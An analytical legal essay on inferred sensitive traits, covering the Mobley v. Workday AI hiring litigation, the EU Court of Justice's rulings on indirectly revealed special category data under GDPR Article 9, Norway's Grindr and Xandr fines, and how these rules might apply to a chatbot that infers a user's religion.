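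Lenders can still be liable for deliberately using proxies, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026) advises them to check for such use. It also warns them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still allow such claims. The rule therefore matters less for mortgages than for car loans or credit cards. It may also not last. Husch Blackwell notes that judges will have the final say on what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means, and that the appeals courts have never clearly settled whether it allows disparate-impact claims. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Opponents of the rule, such as the National Consumer Law Center, say it departs from 50 years of consistent authority.

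### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these rules for AI is a suit against Workday, a Californian company whose software handles job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

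Mobley did not state his race or age, but his CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted this as enough to plead that Workday's tools could "perceive" both. She let the disparate-impact claims go ahead but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged at most that Workday knew about the effects, which is not enough to plead intent.

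Lin also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its tools. At the hearing she had described a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would lack intent because they wouldn't know, so if the vendor could not be liable, nobody would be. She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, which takes no part in choosing applicants even if an employer uses it to filter them by birth date.

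In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact, but dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim because it gave no facts about how the tools would disadvantage her. The plaintiffs then listed proxies, including interruptions in employment and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery (HR Dive, 2026), and in June Lin let the amended claim proceed. That ruling is a weaker endorsement of the theory than some headlines suggested. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that Workday's argument was that the plaintiffs had no permission to add the theory.

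In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

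That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people join such a suit after employers reject them, so their accounts will include rejections wherever they applied. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of all applicants at employers with the feature and at employers without it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

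### Proving an inference that nobody stated

Who has to prove what varies with the type of claim.

| Claim | What the applicant must show | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, direct | Facts suggesting worse treatment because of the trait | That the trait played no part |
| EU and UK, indirect | A criterion that disadvantages the group and the applicant | A legitimate aim and proportionate means |
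| US, disparate treatment | Intent; this burden never moves | A lawful reason, which it need not prove |
| US, disparate impact (Title VII) | A significant gap caused by a specific practice | Job-relatedness and business necessity |

The hiring model's applicants would struggle with the middle column under any of these systems. They get a rejection email but don't see their scores, the other applicants' files or the model, and they may not know that one was used. Some experts say this is one reason there are few suits over AI hiring, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

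A run of rejections can help start a discrimination case, but it proves little alone. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. If every application had the same chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time by luck. Real applicants differ in their chances, so many more would. Lin treated Mobley's record of rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, as sufficient to start a case. In Britain, a Nigerian-born postman who had applied for more than 30 jobs within Royal Mail lost his claim. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that a claimant has to prove facts suggesting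 discrimination before the employer has to disprove it.

European courts can hold secrecy against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned nearly 7% less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The EU court required the company to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to give any information can count as evidence of discrimination. An employer that will not explain its model's rankings therefore takes a risk in the EU. Neither case involved software, and an applicant would still need some initial evidence.

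In *Mobley*, Workday has so far not had to show the plaintiffs the data it used to test its tools for bias. In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, since it had no legal right to obtain them on demand, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce. Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that it stays confidential.

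Missing trait data is a further obstacle. According to Workday, the records the plaintiffs obtained do not include anyone's age, so their expert could not analyse it.

Fagan argues that plaintiffs should be the ones to search for a less discriminatory model, provided they can get the data to test it, because defendants have little reason to look hard for one. *Mobley* suggests that this data is hard to get. Employers and vendors hold the model and the records, and privilege law gives them a reason to keep their own tests confidential.

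If an applicant's expert got access to the model, a paired-prompt test on the CVs would give the most direct evidence of an unstated inference. A consistent drop in rank when "netball" replaces "rugby" would be strong evidence for a direct discrimination claim in Europe, though the company could reply that the model responds to the sport rather than the applicant's sex. In an American disparate-treatment claim, the plaintiff would still have to prove intent. Workday says its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. That may be true without answering the claim, because a model that is never given those characteristics can still infer them.

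### Colorado and other states

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on "high-risk" AI. It would have required employers, lenders and others to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so they would have had to examine their models. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending.

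Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It removes the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and covers only automated tools used in consequential decisions about people. The new law mainly requires transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. These duties could still help applicants prove discrimination, because they may learn that a model took part in a decision and be able to draw on the employer's records. The law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

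Other states differ on whether a discriminatory effect is enough for liability. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A Texas law that took effect at the same time prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The hiring company in the example, which did not intend to discriminate, could therefore be liable under the Illinois law but probably not under the Texas one.

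## What the EU Court of Justice counts as sensitive data

Unlike discrimination law, the GDPR protects an applicant even if the company has not treated her worse. If data about her falls under Article 9, the company can use it only if one of that article's exceptions applies. An ordinary contract with her or the company's legitimate interests can justify using most other personal data, but not this data.

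It therefore matters a great deal whether Article 9 covers data from which a trait can only be inferred. The EU Court of Justice has answered this question mainly in four cases, decided between 2022 and 2026. In each, a national court asked the Court to interpret the GDPR but remained responsible for applying the answer to the facts. An adviser to the Court, called an Advocate General, publishes a non-binding Opinion before the judges decide.

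### A partner's name

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. OT, who ran such a body, filed no declaration and challenged the commission's finding that he should have.

In *OT* (C-184/20), decided on 1 August 2022, the Court first held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner went too far. Listing that person's interests under just "spouse" or "partner" would expose conflicts of interest just as well (paragraph 96). Advertisers and criminals can also see a name on a public website (paragraphs 102 to 104).

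The Lithuanian court had also asked whether a partner's name is sensitive data. The Court accepted that the name is not sensitive in itself (paragraph 119). But readers can usually tell someone's sex from a first name, and so deduce the sexual orientation of both partners.

The wording of Article 9 complicated this. The article covers data "revealing" race, politics, religion or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court agreed in paragraph 123 that "revealing" suits information worked out by deduction or cross-referencing, while "concerning" seems to call for a more direct link. Read literally, the article would protect people against inferences about their religion but not about their sexual orientation.

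The Court rejected that reading for two reasons. First, health data belong to the "concerning" group, yet Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines them as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, so the two words cannot mark a real difference (paragraph 124). Second, the GDPR is meant to give private life a high level of protection, which would be weakened if organisations could avoid Article 9 by handling data that disclose a trait only indirectly (paragraphs 125 to 127).

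The argument from Article 4(15) is the weaker of the two, because it defines only health data, and the GDPR has no matching definition of data about sexual orientation. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the argument from purpose. That argument is strong on these facts, since a hostile reader can learn as much from a list of men with their husbands' names as from a list headed "gay men".

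The formal answer at the end of the judgment is much narrower than the reasoning. The Lithuanian court had asked about political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation. The Court answered only for sexual orientation and publication on a public authority's website. A company that kept such data to itself could have argued that the ruling did not concern it. But paragraph 127 covers any processing of data that may indirectly reveal sensitive information, and the Court has relied on that paragraph ever since.

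The judges did not have to decide whether weak clues count, because a husband's name leaves little doubt that a man is not straight. Their rule also covers straight people, so a woman's declaration that names her husband discloses her orientation too. On the Court's reasoning, a company that publishes the names of its directors' spouses is publishing sensitive data about all of them.

### Visits to other websites

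In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, objected to Meta's terms for Facebook. Through cookies and embedded buttons, Meta recorded what users did on other companies' websites and apps, linked this data to their Facebook accounts and used it. Some of those sites dealt with subjects on the Article 9 list, as a political party's site does.

In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 4 July 2023), the Court held that Meta was processing special category data if its records could reveal information in one of those categories, whether about the user or anyone else (paragraphs 68 and 73). In certain cases, visiting a website or app could be enough, even if the user typed nothing in (paragraph 72).

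In paragraph 69 the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it. This goes further than the ICO's view that profiling people *in order to* infer a special category counts even when the guesses are wrong.

Data can "reveal" a sensitive trait that the person does not have. A court asks whether the data support a conclusion about such a trait, not whether the conclusion is true. Otherwise a man whom an advertiser had wrongly recorded as HIV-positive would have less protection than a man whose record was correct.

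Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, quoted by JD Supra, doubted that it matters whether someone reads a party's website out of interest or support, or that the two can always be told apart. But the Court required the German court to check whether Meta's data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, alone or once linked to users' accounts (paragraph 72). A visit to a weather site would therefore not count just because it could conceivably reveal something sensitive.

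**Data that users publish themselves.** Meta could not easily use the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. Visiting a site does not make the visit public (paragraphs 78 and 79). Clicking a "Like" button makes the click public only if the user, knowing the facts, chose settings that made it accessible to an unlimited number of people or, where no such settings existed, agreed to that access in advance (paragraphs 82 and 83).

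Many of the Likes in Kosinski and colleagues' Facebook study might pass that test today. The exception would then cover the Likes themselves, but it is doubtful that it also covers a sexual orientation that someone else infers from a hundred harmless Likes, since the user never made the orientation public.

In paragraph 89, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate them at that point, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

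The rule has a large effect on tracking. Suppose one website visit in a thousand reveals something sensitive, and visits are independent. A log of 2,000 visits then has an 86% chance of containing at least one sensitive visit. A company might avoid the rule by filtering out sites about health or religion before it stores anything, but the filter would miss visits that are revealing only in combination. The rule is also relevant to developers who train models on pages copied from the web.

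### Medicines without a prescription

A German pharmacist, ND, who trades as Lindenapotheke, has sold medicines on Amazon's marketplace since 2017. The dispute concerned medicines that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and details of the product. A rival pharmacist, DR, sued to stop the sales until customers could consent to ND's use of their health data. DR won in two courts, and ND appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which referred two questions to the EU Court of Justice.

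Fratini and Lo Tauro (2024) focus on whether a competitor may sue. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided on 4 October 2024, the Court held that national law may allow such suits. In countries that permit them, companies with a commercial motive can therefore help enforce Article 9, alongside regulators and the people whose data are involved.

The other question was whether the orders were health data, given that customers often buy for someone else. The Court held that they were. Data are health data if they are "capable of revealing" someone's state of health through "collation or deduction" (paragraph 83). An order meets this test because it links a medicine, and so the conditions it treats, to a person identified by name or address (paragraph 84).

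The Court repeated that accuracy and intention do not matter (paragraph 87) and declined to distinguish between types of medicine (paragraph 89). It held that the orders count as sensitive data even if there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the customer will take the medicine (paragraph 90). If the medicine is for a relative, the order may reveal the relative's health instead, for example when the parcel goes to the relative's home (paragraph 91).

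Under the ruling, online pharmacies can still operate by obtaining explicit consent or relying on the exception for data that are necessary to provide healthcare, for instance under a contract with a health professional (paragraphs 92 and 93).

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (2024) describes paragraph 90 as a "probabilities test". The label is the blog's own and suggests more precision than the Court offered. Suppose that 1,000 people order paracetamol and 700 are buying for themselves, of whom 300 have a headache or a fever and 400 want to keep a packet at home. The chance that a given buyer is unwell is 30%. Paragraph 90 deals only with the chance that a buyer is ordering for themselves, which is 70% in this example. The Court said little about whether those 700 people are unwell, beyond observing that medicines have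 uses.

The Court set no figure and did not say which probability it meant. It could mean the chance that a person has the trait, given the data, or the amount by which the data raise that chance. Under the first reading, in a country where 70% of people belong to one church, any address would make its resident a probable member, even though the address adds no information about religion. Under the second, the increase matters. An order for a medicine used only in a rare disease, for example, might raise the chance from one in 10,000 to one in two. The word "reveal" fits the second reading better, because a clue that is equally common among people with and without a trait reveals nothing about it.

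### The test the Court did not adopt

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had recommended the opposite result. In his Opinion in C-21/23 (2024), he accepted that data can disclose a person's health indirectly, but thought the link between an order for a non-prescription medicine and the buyer's health was too weak. He proposed that courts consider how certain the conclusion is, the context of the processing, and who holds the data.

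Conclusions that are mere suppositions should not count as sensitive data (point 46). For example, people buy paracetamol for many kinds of pain and often keep it at home in case they need it (point 51). They also order for others in the household (point 52), and someone who collects a parcel from a pick-up point may not have to identify themselves precisely (point 53).

Data unrelated to medicine can become health data depending on how they are used. Szpunar took an example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. Details of a journey become health data when a doctor uses them to work out what infection a patient has. Step counts from an app do not, if the app cannot link them to other data about the person and nobody uses them in a medical setting (point 41).

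What a record discloses may depend on who holds it. A health institution may learn more from the same record than an outsider would, because it has the skill to interpret the record and perhaps other records to compare it with (point 48).

The best argument for this approach is that counting every hint about a person would bring much of online shopping under Article 9. Szpunar pointed out that ordering a politician's book may indicate support for the politician, an item of clothing may indicate a religion, and erotic products may indicate a sexual orientation. If all of these counted, shops would have to ask for explicit consent so often that customers would stop reading the requests, which would do nothing for people whose medical records are at risk. Recital 51 of the GDPR also supports Szpunar's approach, because it justifies special protection partly by the risks that the "context" of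 processing can create.

He also pointed out a paradox in point 55. A shop that has to ask for consent to use health data may prompt the buyer to explain who the medicine is for, which would give the shop more certain information about somebody's health than it had before.

Szpunar's test has weaknesses even on its own terms. It considers who holds the data, and ND is a pharmacist, which pointed towards health data, but Szpunar did not weigh that when he applied the test to the orders. He also chose an easy example in paracetamol, since an order for it reveals little about the buyer. Treatments for thrush are also available without a prescription, but they have few other uses, so an order for one reveals more.

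If protection depends on who holds a record, a pharmacy's customer list could lose some protection when it passes to an advertising company. Szpunar partly addressed this problem by asking whether the holder can link the record to other data, which an advertising company often can.

The Court responded to the problem of scale by pointing to the exceptions in Article 9. These exceptions work well for pharmacies, which can use the one for healthcare, but badly for bookshops, which would have to rely on explicit consent in most cases.

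A European retailer that copied Target's pregnancy score would be handling health data, so the score helps show how far the two approaches differ.

| Data | Sensitive for Szpunar? | Sensitive for the Court? |
|---|---|---|
| An order for paracetamol | No | Yes |
| An order for a politician's book | Probably not | Probably |
| Step counts that nobody can link to other data | No | Not decided |
| Travel details that a doctor uses in a diagnosis | Yes | Probably |
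| Receipts that a shop turns into a pregnancy score | Probably | Yes |
| The same receipts, when the shop calculates no score | Probably not | Probably |

The Court's approach regulates a shop's receipts whatever the shop intends to do with them, whereas Szpunar would mostly have regulated how the shop uses them. The Court's approach is stricter for shops, but it also covers a shop that sells its receipts to someone who calculates a score from them.

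### Doping bans

The Court's most recent ruling is the first of the four to place a type of information outside Article 9 in principle. Austrian law requires the country's anti-doping bodies to publish the names of athletes they have banned, with the length of the ban and the reasons. Four athletes objected, and Advocate General Dean Spielmann partly supported them. According to the Court's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-474/24* (2025), he thought that publishing the name of every professional who breaks the rules is contrary to EU law, and that proportionality requires considering the circumstances of each case.

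The Austrian court also asked whether a doping ban is health data, a question on which two Advocates General had disagreed. According to Global Law Experts, Spielmann thought information revealing the use of a banned substance may be health data, partly because it comes from biological tests. In an earlier Austrian case, Tamara Ćapeta thought such information showed only that the athlete had broken a rule.

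The Court took a position between them in *NADA Austria* (C-474/24), decided on 14 July 2026:

- A notice that names the athlete, the offence and the ban, but not the substance or method, in principle says nothing about health (paragraph 65).
- Naming the substance found in the athlete's body is "generally insufficient" to reveal the athlete's health, including future health (paragraph 66).
- Naming the substance, or just its category, may reveal it when combined with other information (paragraph 67). The Court's example was an athlete who takes a banned substance because of a medical condition but has not applied for permission to use it as a treatment (paragraph 68).

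The Austrian court must decide which of these describes the notices in question, since one of the two bodies named substances in its press releases (paragraphs 62 and 69). If the notices are health data, Austria can still try to justify publishing them on grounds of substantial public interest (paragraph 72).

The Court did not adopt the "average reader" test that some descriptions of the case attribute to it, under which a notice would be health data only if an ordinary member of the public could draw the conclusion. The phrase does not occur in paragraphs 55 to 73, where the Court dealt with health data, and the test fits badly with its reasoning there. An ordinary reader would rarely know which illnesses a banned drug treats, and paragraph 67 does not limit the "other information" to what such a reader would have.

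The Court appeared only to apply *OT*. It repeated that Article 9 has a broad meaning and covers data from which someone can learn sensitive information indirectly, by collation or deduction (paragraphs 58 to 60). It did not suggest that any earlier case was wrong.

The outcome is nevertheless hard to reconcile with *Lindenapotheke*. An order for a painkiller is health data even though it reveals very little about the buyer, while proof that an athlete's body contained a particular drug generally is not. The reason is probably that people buy painkillers to treat pain, so an order is some evidence of a condition. A positive test barely changes the odds that an athlete is ill, because athletes mostly take banned substances to win. If this explains the difference, evidence of a condition must reach some minimum strength to count as health data.

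Two details suggest the judges were more cautious this time. They quoted several paragraphs of *Lindenapotheke* but left out paragraph 87, on accuracy and intention, and paragraph 90, on probability. Their example of an athlete with a medical condition also seems to make the answer depend on why the athlete actually took the substance, whereas in *Meta Platforms* the truth about the person made no difference. Both cases fit a reading in which the notice becomes health data when something else known about the athlete, such as an interview about her asthma, lets a reader connect the drug to the illness.

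*NADA Austria* therefore keeps the test from *OT* but gives organisations a new argument, that a clue must support a conclusion about the particular person and a merely conceivable link is not enough. How far this will help them depends on what counts as "other information". The Court did not explain whether the publisher must hold it, whether it must be public, or whether it need only exist somewhere. If it need only exist somewhere, the minimum would disappear, because almost any fact reveals something to a person or model with enough other information.

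A notice that falls outside Article 9 must still follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, including the rule that organisations may use only as much data as they need for their purpose (paragraphs 76 and 77).

### Dating-app users in Norway

Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, and its data protection authority has enforced the wide reading against two companies over Grindr, a location-based dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Like many apps, Grindr has sold advertising space by real-time bidding, an automated auction held as the user's screen loads. Potential buyers receive details about the user to help them decide what to bid. Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, worked for both sellers and buyers in these auctions.

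In 2020, the Norwegian Consumer Council and the privacy campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, which dealt with Grindr first. The authority reasoned that being a Grindr user "strongly indicates" that someone belongs to a sexual minority, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC*. In 2021, it fined the company NOK 65 million, about €6.5 million. The Court took the same view the following year in *OT*.

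Grindr challenged the fine before an appeals board and two courts, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal*. The second court, the Borgarting Court of Appeal, upheld it on 21 October 2025. By then the judges could draw on *OT* and the rulings that followed it. They held that Grindr had disclosed users' orientation by sending advertisers an app identifier that marked them as Grindr users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*. Grindr could not rely on users' consent, because they had to give it to use the service.

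On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian data protection authority fined Xandr NOK 92 million, about €8.5 million (EDPB, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000*, 2026). Xandr had handled records showing at least that a person used Grindr, together with an advertising ID and an IP address. The records did not state anyone's orientation, but the authority classed them as data concerning sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, and the authority held that each company in such an arrangement must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own use of the data.

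The decision shows some practical difficulties of enforcement. Xandr deleted Grindr records during the investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The authority also based the maximum penalty on Xandr's own turnover, which capped it at €20 million. The GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover when that is higher, and 4% of Microsoft's would have been billions.

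Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, called the decision "a valuable precedent" in noyb's *Privacy win* (2026). It is useful for apps and sites whose name reveals the trait, but less so for weaker clues. Using Grindr is such strong evidence that Szpunar's stricter test would probably have covered it too. The popular Likes in Kosinski and colleagues' study were far weaker evidence. The Norwegian cases do not settle whether a company that merely stores a long list of such Likes is handling data about orientation, but a regulator could rely on *Meta Platforms* and *Lindenapotheke* to say that it is.

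Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (Chen, 12 October 2026). It is unclear whether Xandr appealed.

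## What that reading asks of a model that can guess almost anything

A user might ask a chatbot, "Can you reword this email? I can't do Friday between one and two, and for the team lunch I'd need somewhere without pork or alcohol." The user only wants a better email. But the main Muslim prayer of the week falls early on Friday afternoon, and observant Muslims avoid pork and alcohol, so the message is a clue to the user's religion. If 6% of users are Muslim, and Muslim users send messages like this 60 times as often as other users, the chance that this user is Muslim is about 79%.

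None of the Court's four main cases involved a language model, so their application to this message is partly guesswork.

### One message, four moments

The company that runs the chatbot first stores the message with the user's account. On the Court's wide reading, the stored message is probably special category data because it indirectly discloses a religion, and neither the company's intentions nor the accuracy of the guess matters. The company's best reply would rely on *NADA Austria*, where the Court looked for more than a conceivable link to the person. That reply would be stronger if the user had mentioned only pork.

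Because *Meta Platforms* also covers mixed datasets that a company cannot separate, one such message could bring a whole chat history under Article 9. National courts have begun to apply the Court's reasoning to everyday records. Rijo reports that in November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, found that the contents of a shopping cart may be sensitive.

If the company then trains a model on its users' chats, copying the message into the training set raises the same question as storing it. The trained model is a harder case. A model mostly learns general associations from such messages, for example that people who avoid pork and are busy at Friday lunchtime are often Muslim. These are facts about a population, so they are not personal data. But models also memorise some passages word for word, and those passages may name someone.

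Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it stores none. That December, the EDPB took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract those data or obtain them through queries, and it wants authorities to judge this case by case. It also warned that unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful. The opinion restates the rule on mixed datasets but does not otherwise analyse special category data. In a copyright case in November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics which OpenAI's models could reproduce were present in the models themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view.

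On either view, a model does not hold sensitive data about a stranger just because it can guess their religion. The GDPR starts to apply to the stranger when someone enters data about them into the model.

When the user sends the message, the model turns it into internal activity, and a probe might be able to read the user's religion from that activity. No court has decided whether an unstated guess of this kind counts as processing special category data.

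There is a respectable argument that it does. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, which easily covers running a message through a network. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. If a model encodes a user's religion and this changes its reply, the information has an effect on the user. In *SCHUFA* (2023), partly to avoid a gap in people's protection, the Court treated a credit agency's calculation of a score as itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. This shows that the Court is willing to regulate an intermediate step.

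The argument against treating encoding as revealing is that data "reveal" something only if somebody can learn it from them, and nobody at the company reads these numbers. A rule against encoding would also be too broad. Glocker and colleagues recovered patients' race from a network with random weights, so the rule would apply even to networks that have learned nothing.

The question may matter less than it seems. By the data-processing inequality, the model's activity cannot contain more information about this user's religion than the message does. If the message is sensitive, the company already needs an exception before the model runs. If the clue in the message is too weak to count, the guess encoded in the model's activity is no stronger. A separate rule for unstated guesses would therefore matter mainly where the law depends on what a company does with a clue, and the Court's tests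 do not depend on that.

The last moment to consider is the reply. A chatbot that only rewords the email adds no special category data. One that opens with "As a Muslim" or saves "User is Muslim" to its memory does, even if the guess is wrong and the user is a Hindu who avoids alcohol. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saves most of its memories without being asked. A chatbot that suggests three halal restaurants without naming a religion is a harder case, because anyone who reads the log could work out what it assumed.

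| Moment | Likely position under the Court's tests | What the EU Court has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| The company stores the message | Special category data | How strong a clue has to be |
| The company trains on the message | The same for the training set | Whether a developer has to act before anyone complains |
| The company keeps the trained model | Personal data only if someone could extract them | Whether a model can itself contain special category data |
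| The model encodes the user's religion | Unclear | Whether an unstated guess is processing of special category data |
| The reply or saved memory names the religion | Special category data, even if wrong | Whether silent tailoring counts |

### Whose ability to infer?

Each row of the table depends on who must be able to make the deduction. A colleague reading the email would probably notice the clues about religion. The same colleague could not infer a man's sexual orientation from a hundred of his Likes, though a regression could.

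The Court has given no general answer. Its references to cross-referencing data fit badly with a test based on an ordinary reader, which would be the easiest test for companies. The test could instead depend on what the company holding the data can do, and how the Court treats identity gives this some support. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Court's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data (data whose holder has replaced names with codes) are not personal data "in all cases and for every person".

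If the same approach governed sensitive traits, the email about lunch could be special category data at an AI company and ordinary data at a small club. A company's old records could also become sensitive when it acquired a better model, even if nobody had touched them. This effect would be limited by how much the records reveal about those traits.

A test based on what anyone could deduce would avoid these shifts between holders, but it would cover nearly every long record. The choice of test is becoming less important in practice, because a club secretary who can paste an email into a chatbot can infer about as much as the company that built the chatbot.

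### Solove's dilemma

In an essay of October 2026, the American privacy scholar Solove writes, "Whether they recognize inferences or not, privacy laws are in a bind." If a law treats data as sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive trait from them, deciding which data are sensitive becomes nearly impossible. If it doesn't, a company can infer a person's religion from ordinary data instead of asking for it.

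Solove adds that inference undermines consent. A privacy notice lists the data a company collects, but it cannot cover inferences the company has not yet discovered, so people who agree to it do not know what they are disclosing. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies of inference, with traits ranging from income to religion.

Solove's earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does*, states the first half of the dilemma more bluntly, arguing that if inferences count, nearly all personal data can be sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law now.

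That is too strong for single items such as "Running late, start without me", from which even the best model can learn almost nothing about the sender's religion. It is much closer to the truth for the records that companies keep, such as chat histories, card payments and months of browsing. A message ten times as common among Muslims as among others is only a sixth as strong a clue as the one about lunch, but it would still put the chance that its sender is Muslim at 39%. Two independent messages of that strength, neither of which looks sensitive alone, would raise it to 86%.

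The other half of the dilemma is harder to dispute, because a rule that protected only stated traits would have let Grindr sell lists of its users as long as the lists did not state that the users were gay.

### Four ways out

Several writers and regulators have sought a position between the two extremes. The most familiar approach is to consider purpose and context, as Advocate General Szpunar proposed in *Lindenapotheke*. Britain's ICO does something similar with surnames, many of which are associated with an ethnic group or religion. Its guidance treats a list of surnames as special category data only if the organisation uses the names as an indicator of either, for instance to market something to one group.

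A test of purpose works well for a shop that calculates a pregnancy score, because a court can identify the shop's purpose. It works badly for a chatbot, because a language model learns to associate Friday lunchtimes with Islam when this helps it predict text, even if nobody at the company intended it. The test would therefore excuse a company that never checked for such associations.

Under the ICO's guidance, too, data are likely to be special category data if an organisation can infer a trait from them with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Data that allow only a possible inference or an educated guess are not, unless the organisation sets out to make that inference or treats people differently because of it. British courts are free to follow this approach because EU rulings made after 2020 do not bind them.

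On these figures, the message about lunch, at 79%, would probably be over the threshold, and the weaker message, at 39%, under it. But the company can't know which side a message falls on without estimating the user's religion, so applying the test more conscientiously would mean more religious profiling. Szpunar saw the same problem with asking customers for consent. A threshold also needs a rule for when a growing history crosses it, which the ICO's wording doesn't provide.

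Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating the inference itself in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which are hard-to-verify inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations and are used for important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person affected could challenge the inference afterwards.

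Colorado's privacy rules already have a separate category for "sensitive data inferences", such as a person's religion deduced from their phone's visits to a mosque. According to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, a company has to delete such an inference within hours unless an exception applies, such as the person's consent.

Rules of this kind fit the chatbot better than either extreme, because they cover the line "User is Muslim" in its memory but not the message itself. They work less well for inferences that nobody writes down. A company can't justify or delete a guess it doesn't know its model has made, so the rules would need to make companies test whether their models tailor answers to unrecorded guesses. The rules would also do little about a company that sells raw histories and lets the buyer draw the inferences.

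In the earlier article, Solove proposes that the law stop classifying data and regulate according to harm and risk. A list of purchases would then need strong protection when a company uses it to set insurance prices and little when the company uses it to restock shelves. This avoids the absurdity of treating every shopping list like a medical file. But harm is often visible only afterwards, and the person harmed may never learn why. A list of Grindr users is dangerous before anyone misuses it. Any workable version would need rules set in advance about which situations are risky, and data revealing sexual orientation would be an obvious candidate.

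### The exceptions a provider might use

If the Court's wide reading stands, a chatbot company needs one of Article 9's ten exceptions as well as an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. Rijo notes that most of the ten suit hospitals, employers and public authorities, and that advertisers can realistically use only explicit consent. Chatbot companies don't have many more options than advertisers.

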